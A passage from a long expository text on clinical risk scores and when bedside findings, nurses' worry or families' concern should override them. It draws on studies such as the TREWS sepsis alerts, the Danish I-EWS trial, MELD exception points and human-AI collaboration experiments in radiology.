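- the outcome, determined in the same way whether or not the finding was present

Hospital records usually don't meet the second requirement, because nurses may write down mottled skin when they see it but seldom record its absence. A blank could mean that the skin was normal or that nobody looked. The examiners should also be the ordinary staff who will use the result. If they often disagree about the sign, c will be smaller than it would be for experts, and that smaller value is the correct one for their ward.

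The number of patients also matters, especially the number with the disease. In the example with 1,000 patients, 100 of them with sepsis, the 95% confidence interval for the threefold difference in odds runs from about 1.9 to 4.6. With 100 patients and the same proportions, it would run from 0.7 to 12, which is too wide to be useful. Collecting 100 cases of newborn sepsis would take around 200,000 births, which is why Escobar and colleagues selected a sample of uninfected babies for comparison instead of reading every file.

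Using a single c also assumes that the finding carries the same weight at every level of risk. Mottled skin might add a lot when the score is low and almost nothing when it is 60%. With enough data, the hospital can test this by adding a term for the finding multiplied by the score's log-odds. In any case, it should check the equation on patients whose data weren't used to fit it, and refit it when the model that produces the score changes.

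Most clinicians will not have such an equation for the sign they have found, but they can still check whether the overlap matters by calculating the risk twice, once with the full likelihood ratio and once with a multiplier of 1. For the mottled patient with a score of 10%, the results are 36% and 10%. Both results lead to the same decision if the treatment threshold is 5% or 50%. If the threshold is 25%, the decision depends on the overlap, and a further test or a repeat examination in an hour is probably more useful than more calculation.

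## Deciding when a bedside finding should override the score

Many bedside findings have no published likelihood ratio, and some are so rare that nobody will ever measure one. A clinician who makes such a finding can't calculate a combined risk but still has to decide whether it justifies an override, which means acting against the recommendation of the score or its attached protocol.

### Meehl's broken leg

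Paul Meehl usually sided with the formula, but he accepted that people should sometimes override it. In his best-known example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then their doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. The equation has no term for fractures, so its estimate stays at 90%, but nobody sensible would rely on it.

The broken-leg example is persuasive because a fracture is easy to confirm, keeps nearly everyone at home whatever their habits, and is too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula. Few bedside findings meet all three conditions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians identify too many such exceptions. When clinicians are free to override a formula, they correct some of its mistakes but replace a larger number of its correct predictions with wrong ones. The three psychologists thought that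 clinicians who overrode the formula less often might outperform it, but nobody had tested this properly at the time.

Overriding a score too freely can make decisions worse. Suppose a score leads to the right decision in 80 of 100 patients, and a clinician reverses the decision in 20 of them. If the clinician picked those 20 at random, 16 right decisions would become wrong and 4 wrong ones would become right, so the total would fall from 80 to 68. To break even, the score must be wrong in at least half of the patients the clinician picks. Because it is wrong in only a fifth of patients overall, the reason for overriding must be at least four times as common among patients the score gets wrong as among those it gets right. For a score that is right 90% of the time, the reason must be at least nine times as common, so fewer overrides are justified when the score is more accurate. These figures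 treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they seldom are.

A general feeling that this patient is different doesn't meet that standard. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied to this kind of argument with the example of Russian roulette. Someone forced to play only once would still care whether the gun held one bullet or five. Every patient is unique in some way, so a clinician who wants to override the score needs a specific fact about this one.

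### Questions to ask before overriding

1. Is the finding outside the score's inputs? A fast pulse is no reason to override a score that already uses the pulse. The clinician should also consider whether another input, such as a lactate result, reflects the same problem.
2. Would another examiner find it? If in doubt, ask a colleague to look, without saying what the finding is.
3. How strongly does it bear on this outcome? Yellow skin is an important sign of liver disease but weak evidence about whether the patient has pneumonia.
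4. What would each mistake cost this patient? Treating someone who doesn't have the disease and failing to treat someone who does are rarely equally harmful.

If the score already includes the finding, or a colleague can't confirm it, the case for an override is usually weak, though the finding may still be a good reason to examine the patient again. A finding that doesn't change the probability of disease can still justify an override if it changes how much harm a wrong decision would do.

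### Changing the probability or changing the consequences

Mottled skin raises the estimated chance of sepsis. The dialysis catheter in the Henderson case barely changed that estimate, but it made giving a large volume of fluid more dangerous.

In this example, a clinician is deciding whether to give fluids to two patients who each have a 30% risk of sepsis. The figures are invented, and the units of harm and benefit are arbitrary.

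| | Healthy kidneys | On dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without sepsis (H) | 1 | 6 |
| Benefit with sepsis (B) | 9 | 4 |
| Treatment threshold, H / (H + B) | 10% | 60% |
| Average gain from fluids at 30% risk | 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = +2 | 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6 = −3 |
| Decision | Give fluids | Do not give fluids |

Both columns follow from the assumption that fluids do 5 extra units of harm to a patient on dialysis, with or without sepsis. That lowers the benefit from 9 to 4 and raises the harm from 1 to 6. The score of 30% can be accurate for both patients. To reach the same decision by disputing the probability, a nurse would need evidence that lowered the risk from 30% to below 10%, and a catheter is not such evidence.

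The higher threshold applies only to fluids. Dialysis changes the harms and benefits of antibiotics much less. If the threshold for antibiotics is still around 10%, the patient on dialysis should get them at a 30% risk. Cancelling the whole sepsis protocol because of the catheter would therefore be a mistake.

When a protocol ties an order to an alert, its designers choose one alarm threshold to suit patients with typical harms and benefits, and the alert shows only that the score has crossed it. If a sepsis alert comes with an order for fluids, a nurse who objects to the fluids seems to be denying that the patient has sepsis. A colleague can reply that the score is usually right, which may be true but doesn't settle whether this patient should get fluids. It would be safer for the alert to trigger an examination, and for each order to list its own exceptions, such as "ask a physician before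 giving fluids to a patient on dialysis".

Some findings affect both the probability of disease and the threshold for treatment. Pus around a dialysis catheter makes sepsis more likely, while the patient's kidney failure makes fluids more dangerous. The clinician should raise the probability of sepsis and the threshold for giving fluids separately, because a single impression that the case is "more worrying" could lead to more fluids when the patient needs antibiotics and less fluid.

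Clinicians can also be wrong about the consequences of treatment, so the belief that a standard volume of fluid will harm any patient on dialysis needs evidence as much as a belief about sepsis does. But a sepsis risk score does not estimate the risk of fluid overload, so studies in which formulas outperformed clinicians are no reason to prefer the score to a clinician's judgment of that risk.

### Overriding upward and downward

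An upward override means acting despite a low score, and a downward override means standing down despite a high one. When the reason is a change in probability, the evidence needed depends on how far the score is from the treatment threshold:

Likelihood ratio needed = odds at the threshold / odds from the score

With a threshold of 10%, the results are:

| Score | Decision from the score alone | Likelihood ratio needed to reverse it |
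|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do not treat | Above 11 |
| 4% | Do not treat | Above 2.7 |
| 30% | Treat | Below 0.26 |
| 60% | Treat | Below 0.07 |

For a patient with a score of 4%, mottled skin with a likelihood ratio of 5 would justify treatment. If the score already reflects half of that evidence, the effective likelihood ratio is only 2.24, which isn't quite enough.

A reassuring appearance is a weak reason to override a score downward. In the earlier example, the absence of mottling had a likelihood ratio of 0.56, which would lower a 30% risk only to 19%. Among the newborns in Escobar and colleagues' study, looking well had a ratio of 0.36. Even if that ratio held in adults, a patient with a score of 30% who looked well would still have a 13% risk.

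The threshold already accounts for the harm of missing a case, which is why it is as low as 10%. A doctor who demands extra certainty before deciding not to act counts that harm twice. But there are other reasons to treat overriding the score upward differently from overriding it downward.

An upward override can start with a simple step, such as repeating the vital signs, ordering a lactate test or asking a senior colleague to come. These steps require much less evidence than treatment does, so a nurse's unexplained sense that something is wrong is enough to justify them, though an unexplained impression would be a poor reason to withhold antibiotics from a patient with a high score.

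Clinicians usually have the best grounds for overriding a score downward when they can explain why it is high. If a loose finger clip gave an oxygen reading of 82% and the refitted clip reads 97%, the clinician should correct the input and recalculate the score. This isn't strictly an override, because the clinician can still follow the new score.

Mistaken downward overrides are also harder to discover. If a doctor cancels the blood culture and sends the patient home, the hospital may never learn that the patient had sepsis. This is the selective labels problem, in which some outcomes are seen only for patients clinicians chose to test, admit or treat. A clinician who overrides a high score should therefore set a time to re-examine the patient, perhaps in an hour, and write down what would change the decision.

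People may also predict one outcome better than the other. Grove and Meehl describe a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, which they believe was the first comparison of a formula with expert judgement. Three prison psychiatrists predicted successful parole slightly better than a simple count of 21 favourable factors, but they were much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone. A hospital evaluating its clinicians' overrides should assess those that raise the estimated risk separately from those that lower it.

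### Confirmed and dismissed sepsis alerts

The most detailed figures on how clinicians respond to a score come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning model for sepsis developed at Johns Hopkins University. Over two years at five hospitals in and around Maryland, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and flagged 31,591, including 82% of the 9,805 that researchers later classed as sepsis.

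A clinician who opened an alert could record whether the patient currently had sepsis. Clinicians did this for 89% of alerts, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The table combines the published counts and percentages, so some cells are approximate.

| Clinician's evaluation | Later classed as sepsis | Not sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
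| Dismissed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |
| Total | about 7,600 | about 20,650 | 28,243 |

About 27% of the evaluated patients had sepsis, including 51% of those whose alert the clinician confirmed and about one in eight of those whose alert the clinician dismissed. Confirmation therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, and dismissal about 0.4. Since an alert had already fired for all these patients, the clinicians seem to have added information beyond the alert itself.

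These ratios probably overstate the clinicians' accuracy. Some clinicians evaluated the alert hours later, when they may have had new test results. Those who confirm an alert also tend to order cultures and antibiotics, which can make the patient more likely to be counted as a case later. On the other hand, some dismissals may have been correct at the time because the patient developed sepsis only afterwards.

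Even at face value, a dismissal did not always justify taking no further action, because one in eight is 12.5%, above the 10% threshold in the example. The clinicians may have treated many of these patients for other reasons or changed their minds later, but dismissing an alert should not end monitoring of the patient.

The study also examined which alerts clinicians wrongly dismissed. This analysis covered 2,463 alerts for patients who had sepsis and a substantial course of antibiotics, and whose alert a clinician had evaluated within three hours. Clinicians dismissed 712 of these alerts, or 29%. They were more likely to do so if the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis, was younger or was severely ill in other ways.

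A missing symptom is a reasonable ground for doubting an alert, but symptoms are also likely to be missing when the alert is early or the case is unusual, which is when an alert could help most. Clinicians also wrongly dismissed alerts more often from 3 pm to 7 am, even after the researchers adjusted for how patients presented. The time of day is not evidence about the patient, so some of these overrides probably had more to do with workload.

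Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or did not evaluate it in that time. Part of that gap must come from obvious cases, which clinicians confirm and treat quickly.

For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used TREWS at one of the hospitals. Physicians said that when they disagreed with the system, they relied on their own judgement. Several clinicians mentioned visible cues and other information from being with the patient, and an emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see." They did not think an explanation of how the model reached its result in a particular case would change their decisions. Evidence from trials might persuade them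 to act before symptoms appeared, as might the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

This hospital's version of TREWS alerted clinicians only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, so they usually had something to check at the bedside. Henry and colleagues think this helped clinicians trust the system. Waiting for a sign also delays the warning. The interviews came from a single hospital where the system was popular, and even there one clinician worried about colleagues who follow a tool's instructions "and stop assessing".

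*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. It attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as well as the model's failings, and it credits TREWS's better record largely to the nurses and doctors who helped design it. This explanation for TREWS's record is plausible, but the two systems also differ in accuracy and in how much support hospitals gave them. Ignoring an alert is also different from overriding it, because a nurse who never opens an alert has not compared it with her bedside findings.

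### Overrides in primary care

At Oregon Health & Science University, clinicians overrode scores much less often. In 2018 its primary care clinics began using an Epic model that predicts whether a patient will visit an emergency department or be hospitalized within the next year. The model sorts patients into five risk categories, from 0 to 4. The clinics asked doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to review their own patients' scores and either keep each one or move it up or down one category.

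Clinicians reviewed 47,940 scores in under six months, leaving 85.7% unchanged, lowering 7.5% and raising 6.8%. During 2019, 32% of the patients whose scores they had raised visited the emergency department, went into hospital or died, compared with 26% of those whose scores they had lowered. Clinicians could only lower scores that were above zero, so the patients whose scores they lowered started with a higher predicted risk. The small gap therefore doesn't mean the changes were poor. A fair test would compare patients with the same original score.

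The researchers instead compared the two sets of scores across all patients. The clinicians' version had a significantly higher AUC for emergency visits, admissions and deaths. This is good evidence that limited overrides can improve a score, but the original score was fairly easy to improve. Epic reported an AUC of 0.63 to 0.78, and the inputs were little more than past visits, insurance, relationship status and 12 diagnoses. Family doctors know much more than that about their patients. In interviews, nine of the clinicians mentioned the severity of a patient's illness, mental health, social support and how well the patient managed their own care.

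Clinicians also said that they sometimes raised a score to get a patient extra help, whatever they thought the risk was. The clinics used the scores to choose patients for care management, in which staff coordinate care and offer support. A patient at moderate risk with nobody at home might benefit from it more than one at higher risk with a capable family. Clinicians could record this judgement about consequences only by changing a score meant to measure probability. Raising the score may have been right for the patient even though it made the prediction worse.

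Clinicians were also more likely to raise the scores of Black patients. It is unclear whether they did so because of bias or because they saw real risks that the model missed. Among Black patients alone, the improvement in AUC was not statistically significant.

### Scores that changed almost nothing

In the Dutch MARS-ED trial, physicians saw a risk score only after forming their own judgment. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The score, RISKINDEX, uses age, sex and at least four routine laboratory tests to estimate the risk of death within 31 days. It does not use vital signs or examination findings.

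Physicians in the emergency department at Maastricht fully assessed each patient, then rated from 1 to 10 how worried they were and how ill the patient was. They also said whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, they then saw the RISKINDEX score beside the average risk for people of the same age and sex. The researchers asked these patients' physicians whether they had expected the score and whether they wanted to change the treatment plan.

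ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) gives the results for 1,303 patients, of whom 90 died within 31 days.

| Predictor of death within 31 days | AUC |
|---|---|
| RISKINDEX | 0.84 |
| Physician's rating of severity | 0.76 |
| Physician's rating of concern | 0.74 |
| Surprise question | 0.73 |
| NEWS and two other standard scores | 0.65 to 0.75 |

This comparison slightly disadvantages the surprise question, because a yes-or-no answer can't rank patients as finely as a scale can. Even so, a few blood tests predicted death better than physicians who had examined the patient.

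The physicians saw the score for 644 patients. It was higher than they expected in 26.6% of cases and lower in 24.6%, about 330 patients in all, but they changed the plan for only one of the 644. Each group had 45 deaths, and admissions, intensive care use and length of stay were similar. The trial was too small to detect most effects on patients' health.

RISKINDEX made no recommendations, so physicians had little to override, and this result does not show 329 unjustified overrides. A higher risk of death does not show which treatment would lower it, and for a frail patient with advanced cancer there may be none. The researchers did offer some possible changes, including another assessment, more tests and admission to intensive care. It is hard to believe that these were worthwhile for only one, if any, of the roughly 170 patients whose risk was higher than the physician expected.

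The timing may have mattered too, since the physicians had just committed themselves to a plan.

A tool can also fail to change decisions because physicians don't use it. SHAKED, a system built on several language models, suggests diagnoses and treatments to emergency physicians at Rambam, a hospital in Haifa. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study in Nature Medicine that included 1,138 patients and compared two parallel emergency units, one with the system and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

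Each extra hour on shift cut a physician's odds of opening the system by 28%. A physician with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 17% chance six hours later. Yesil attributes the overall decline to tiredness, but tiredness within a shift can't easily explain a fall over four weeks, because physicians work long shifts in the first week as well as the last. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or physicians learned which cases the system helped with. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

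Patients stayed for an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, a difference that could be due to chance. According to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), the developers said that six months of use had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. The study's figures deserve more weight because it had a comparison unit.

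### Giving the score the wrong weight

Clinicians who consider a score may still misjudge how much it should count. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied this in an experiment first reported in 2023. They asked radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest x-rays, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that 227 radiologists took part.

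The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but the AI's predictions did not help on average. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reports a related experiment, Agarwal and colleagues identified two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

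An invented case shows how these mistakes interact. A disease has a prior probability of 10%. The radiologist's own reading has a likelihood ratio of 6, and so does the AI's prediction. The right answer depends on how much of the AI's evidence the radiologist has already used:

| Share of the AI's evidence already in the radiologist's reading | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Half | 62% |
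| All | 40% |

A radiologist who ignores the overlap but habitually gives the AI half its proper weight will answer 62% every time. That is correct if the overlap is half, too low if the AI detected something the radiologist missed, and too high if both estimates are based on the same shadow. Telling clinicians to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not solve this. They need to know what its prediction is based on, and the input audit is meant to provide that information.

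Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by AI. That may be right for x-rays, where both work from the same image, but it is less practical at the bedside, where someone has to examine the patient anyway.

Clinicians may also behave differently in daily practice than in an experiment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* examines an AI that hospitals use to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Disagreement between radiologists and the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have started to defer to it. Either change would reduce overrides, so a hospital can't judge its clinicians by how often they agree with a score.

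### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. Most of the experiments were not about medicine, and they tested systems much weaker than today's.

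Stronger AI has not solved the problem. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone still scored slightly higher than the physicians who used it. As AI improves, there will be more decisions that a person's changes tend to make worse, at least when the person and the AI have the same information.

Emergency nurses usually have information that a model lacks, but that does not guarantee a better prediction. DHInsights describes a study in which nurses and a machine-learning system predicted which patients would need admission. The system was a few percentage points more accurate, and adding the nurses' predictions to it did not improve it.

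That result counts against routine adjustment of a good score, but it provides little evidence about overriding the score for a rare, decisive finding. If such a finding turns up in one patient in 200, and overriding the score always corrects a mistake, overall accuracy rises by only half a percentage point. Most studies would miss a gain that small. A hospital could look for it by recording the reason for each override and the patient's outcome, including when the override turned out to be wrong.

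## Letting clinicians adjust the score or add their concern

Clinicians often override a score without leaving a record that anyone can learn from. A hospital can instead let them enter their judgement in the scoring system, where colleagues can see it and researchers can check it later. Four designs for this are common.

| Design | Examples | Who decides how much judgement counts | Main assumption |
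|---|---|---|---|
| Scored item | Wells score, HEART score | Researchers, from past patients | An impression means much the same whoever forms it |
| Limited adjustment | American College of Surgeons risk calculator, Danish Individual Early Warning Score | The clinician, within set limits | Clinicians know what the score left out and roughly how much it matters |
| Exception | Liver allocation score (MELD) | A panel or a standing rule | There is time to review each case |
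| Separate trigger | Nurses' or families' concern | Nobody, because any concern prompts a check | A needless check does little harm |

### Judgement as a scored item

The Wells score estimates how likely a patient is to have a pulmonary embolism. Six of its seven items are signs or facts: signs of a clot in the leg (3 points), a heart rate above 100 (1.5), recent surgery or immobility (1.5), a previous clot (1.5), coughing up blood (1) and cancer (1). The seventh is the doctor's opinion, and the patient gets 3 points if the doctor thinks an embolism is more likely than any other diagnosis.

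In the two-level version of the score, patients with more than 4 points usually go straight to a scan, and the rest have a blood test first. A patient with a fast heart rate and no other scored findings gets 1.5 points if the doctor favours another diagnosis and 4.5 if not, so the doctor's opinion alone decides whether the patient skips the blood test.

The doctor may suspect an embolism partly because of the fast heart rate, which already earns points of its own. But when researchers fit the weights of all the items together, as in the regression for mottled skin, the points for the doctor's opinion reflect only what it usually adds to the other items. Those points will still be wrong for a doctor whose opinions are unusually good or bad.

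Such an item isn't essential. The revised Geneva score for the same disease leaves out the doctor's opinion, and comparisons have generally found it about as accurate as the Wells score.

The HEART score, for patients with chest pain, gives 0 to 2 points each for history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin. The history points depend on how suspicious the doctor finds the patient's account. A 50-year-old smoker with a slightly abnormal electrocardiogram and a normal troponin has 3 points before the history is counted, which is low risk. If the doctor finds the account moderately suspicious, the total is 4, and the patient usually stays for more tests. Another doctor may well rate the same account differently. The newborn sepsis calculator leaves less room for such disagreement, because its examination categories have numerical limits.

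### Adjustments within limits

The American College of Surgeons offers an online calculator that uses the planned operation and about 20 facts about the patient to estimate the risk of death and complications. The surgeon can then mark the risk as somewhat or significantly higher than the estimate, and the calculator determines how far the figures move. Its instructions limit this to rare cases and to reasons the surgeon hasn't already entered as data, a sensible rule against double counting.

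Surgeons can't lower the estimate. This stops a surgeon who is keen to operate from making the operation look safer than it is. But if the original estimates are right on average, raising some of them and lowering none makes the average too high.

The largest test of an adjustable score, *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score* (Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues, 2022), compared NEWS with the Individual Early Warning Score (I-EWS) at eight Danish hospitals. I-EWS starts with the ordinary NEWS total. The nurse can then subtract up to 4 points, add up to 6, or enter 0 to leave the total unchanged.

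The trial's protocol, *Adjusting Early Warning Score by clinical assessment* (Nielsen, Schultz and colleagues, 2020), explains that nurses could consider their immediate impression of the patient, their experience of the diseases on their ward, and any worries that the patient or relatives expressed. The steering committee chose the limits of −4 and +6 on the adjustment through discussion among experts. These limits are wide. In the standard British scheme, a NEWS of 7 calls for an emergency response, but subtracting 4 makes it a 3, which normally needs only a ward nurse's attention.

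Nielsen and colleagues hoped that I-EWS would reduce how often staff had to score each patient, without increasing deaths. They randomised whole hospitals. Half began with I-EWS and half with NEWS, and each hospital switched to the other score after six and a half months. The trial included adults who stayed more than 24 hours.

| | I-EWS | NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 46,470 | 44,494 |
| Died within 30 days | 4.6% | 4.3% |
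| Scorings per patient per day | 3.10 | 3.14 |

This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 0.5 percentage points of mortality. Estimated mortality was 0.22 points higher with I-EWS, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 points lower to 0.48 points higher. I-EWS narrowly passed because the upper end of that interval was just below the margin.

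The trial makes it unlikely that I-EWS causes more than 50 extra deaths per 10,000 patients, but it doesn't rule out 40. The central estimate of 22 would mean about 100 extra deaths in the I-EWS group, although the whole difference could be due to chance.

That uncertainty is harder to accept because hospitals gained very little in return. A fall of 0.04 scorings per patient per day is about one fewer scoring a day on a ward with 30 patients. The saving may be even smaller, because the published relative reduction, 0.64%, is half what the two averages imply.

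Mortality was higher with I-EWS among surgical patients, and the researchers advise caution in using it for them. Nurses might mistake a fast pulse after an operation for a sign of pain when the patient is bleeding, but the trial doesn't establish this. The finding could also be a fluke, since the protocol listed 17 subgroups and about one in 20 such comparisons will look significant by chance. Even so, a surgical ward has little reason to take the risk for such a small saving. Mortality was also higher with I-EWS at the hospitals that used it in autumn and winter, which the researchers attribute to the season.

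### What the Danish trial leaves open

The trial mainly compared a nurse's adjustment of the total score with a doctor's adjustment of single measurements, because the control periods also allowed clinical judgement. In those periods, doctors could tell the system which values were acceptable for a particular patient, such as a low oxygen saturation in someone with chronic lung disease. The system then adjusted every score automatically, for 24 hours if the change was temporary, or otherwise until a doctor revised it or the patient went home. The protocol cites two earlier studies in which adjustments like the doctors' reduced alerts but also made the score less sensitive to deaths and intensive care admissions.

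Most scores probably stayed the same under I-EWS. In a two-week pilot, nurses lowered 876 of 4,585 scores (19%) and raised 116 (2.5%), leaving nearly four in five unchanged. This overlap makes similar mortality under the two systems easier to achieve and less informative about the adjustments themselves.

The comparator also matters, because if NEWS saves few lives, a worse score could still be non-inferior to it. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, reviewed 20 studies of hospitals with and without NEWS. Across the 11 studies they pooled, the odds of death in hospital were 21% lower with NEWS (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.66 to 0.94). But 17 of the 20 studies only compared outcomes before and after NEWS was introduced, and the reviewers rated the evidence as low-certainty. Nielsen and colleagues would have liked a control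 group with no score, but NEWS was so widespread in Denmark that they considered this impossible for practical and political reasons.

The trial shows that a large hospital system can collect nurses' adjustments to the score. In the first period, nurses filled in the adjustment field for 95% of complete sets of vital signs, helped by a warning that appeared when they left it blank. The trial does not show that the adjustments made the score more accurate or that they were harmless.

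Another Danish trial, of the Copenhagen Triage Algorithm, showed a clearer gain. The algorithm combines a vital-sign score with a nurse's assessment on arrival. According to Nielsen and colleagues' summary of the cluster-randomised trial, 30-day mortality was non-inferior to that with traditional triage, and the algorithm put patients in significantly less urgent categories, which could free staff for sicker patients. However, the algorithm replaced the whole triage system, so the trial can't separate the effect of the nurse's judgement from that of the new rules.

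### Exceptions decided by a panel

In liver transplantation, by contrast, the United States took bedside judgement out of a score and then let some of it back in. Until 2002, it ranked patients waiting for a liver partly by a score that included ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and encephalopathy (confusion caused by liver failure), which doctors graded by examination. These grades vary between doctors, and a doctor who wanted a liver for a patient had a motive to grade severely.

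The replacement, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), originally used only three blood tests: bilirubin, creatinine and a measure of clotting. It predicts death from liver failure over the next three months, which is not the main risk for some patients. Someone with a small liver cancer may have nearly normal blood tests, but the cancer can grow until a transplant would no longer help.

Such patients can receive exception points, which give them a higher place on the list than their blood tests would. Standing rules cover common situations, and a panel of transplant specialists considers the others. The transplant centre has to apply again every few months.

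Officials have had difficulty deciding how many points an exception is worth. The first rules for liver cancer gave too many points. Patients with liver cancer exceptions received transplants faster than other patients on the list and were less likely to die or become too ill while waiting, so officials reduced their advantage several times. Regional panels also differed in what they approved, and a national board took over in 2019.

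A blood test later recovered some of the lost information. Patients with severe ascites often have low blood sodium, and the United States added sodium to the allocation score in 2016. Adding an input like this seems right when clinicians keep asking for the same correction to a score.

Using laboratory values did not end manipulation either. Dialysis raises a patient's MELD score, and in the years after 2012 German auditors found that several transplant centres had reported dialysis that patients had not received.

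A panel would be much too slow for a patient who may have sepsis. But a hospital could use one to settle recurring questions in advance, such as which oxygen levels are acceptable in chronic lung disease.

### Nurses' worry

A clinician's concern can also prompt action without changing the score. Many hospitals let nurses call the medical emergency team, often known as the rapid response team, solely because they are worried about a patient.

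In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) collected 170 descriptions of nurses' worry from 18 studies and reduced them to 37 signs in 10 groups. The signs include noisy breathing, clammy skin, restlessness, a patient who isn't recovering as expected, and simply knowing that something is wrong. Nurses worried both when vital signs had changed and when they had not.

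Douw and colleagues distinguish between hospitals where staff can call the team because of worry alone and those where worry only adds points to a score. The second approach makes an early call harder, because the vital signs must have deteriorated too. In I-EWS, for example, a nurse who adds the full 6 points to a NEWS of 0 is still one point short of the usual emergency level.

In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four Mayo Clinic wards rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and again if it changed. A rating of 2 or more meant that the nurse thought the patient was deteriorating. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts.

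| Nurse's worry | Risk of transfer to intensive care per patient-day | Likelihood ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any level | 0.15% | – |
| 3 or 4 | 2.6% | 17.8 (15.2–20.9) |
| 4 | 5.8% | 40.4 (27.1–60.1) |

The AUC was 0.92 or 0.96, depending on how the researchers grouped the ratings. Both figures are very high for any predictor, but they should be discounted heavily for two reasons. First, the nurses had seen the vital signs, so the likelihood ratios include information already in NEWS, and multiplying a NEWS-based risk by 40 would count that information twice. Second, nurses contacted a doctor or other senior clinician in at least 93% of cases in which their worry rose to 2 or more, and that contact could itself lead to a transfer.

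Independent reviewers looked at 492 possible deteriorations without knowing the nurse's rating, which provides a check that doesn't depend on transfers. In 380 cases (77%), they agreed that the patient was deteriorating and needed a bedside assessment. Agreement was 68% for nurses in their first year and 79% for the rest. Since the reviewers looked only at cases that nurses had identified, this doesn't show how many deteriorations the nurses missed.

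A Brazilian study had similar problems with cause and effect. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,634 calls to a rapid response team in São Paulo. Nurses' worry alone prompted 27% of the calls, and 40% of those patients went to intensive care, compared with 50% of patients whose vital signs alone prompted the call.

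Gentil and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish why outcomes were better. Worry may have improved them, as the title implies, perhaps because help came sooner, or the patients may have been less ill. The result does count against the suspicion that nurses call for trivial reasons, since two in five of the patients for whom worry was the only reason to call needed intensive care.

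Worry is easier to teach and compare if a hospital breaks it into parts. In *When Nurses Worry*, Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) point out that hospitals often use worry as a criterion even though its meaning isn't always clear. The Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score is a checklist of specific changes. According to Romero-Brufau and colleagues, it improved on calling criteria that used vital signs alone, in a study that did not include medical wards.

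### Families' concern

Parents know how their child normally behaves, which no hospital score measures. Some Australian hospitals let families demand an urgent review under schemes such as Ryan's Rule. Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health* notes that many families don't know about these schemes or may not feel confident enough to use them.

Monash Health, a hospital group in Melbourne, therefore had its staff ask the parent or carer one question before each set of vital signs after triage: "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results for more than 24,000 children over 26 months.

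| | Carer worried at least once | No recorded worry |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to intensive care | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Put on a ventilator | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Died during the admission | 0.1% | 0.02% |

After adjustment for other factors, a carer's concern was more strongly associated with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was. In about 19% of cases, the concern came before the first abnormal vital sign, typically by more than seven hours.

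The way staff collected the answers probably exaggerates the association. HealthDay's *caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025) reports 189,708 answers, covering only 24,239 of 73,845 eligible children. Staff may have been more likely to ask about children who looked ill. These children had about eight answers each on average, and frequent checks on a sick child give the parent more chances to say yes. Staff also escalated care when a parent was worried, which could make admission to intensive care more likely.

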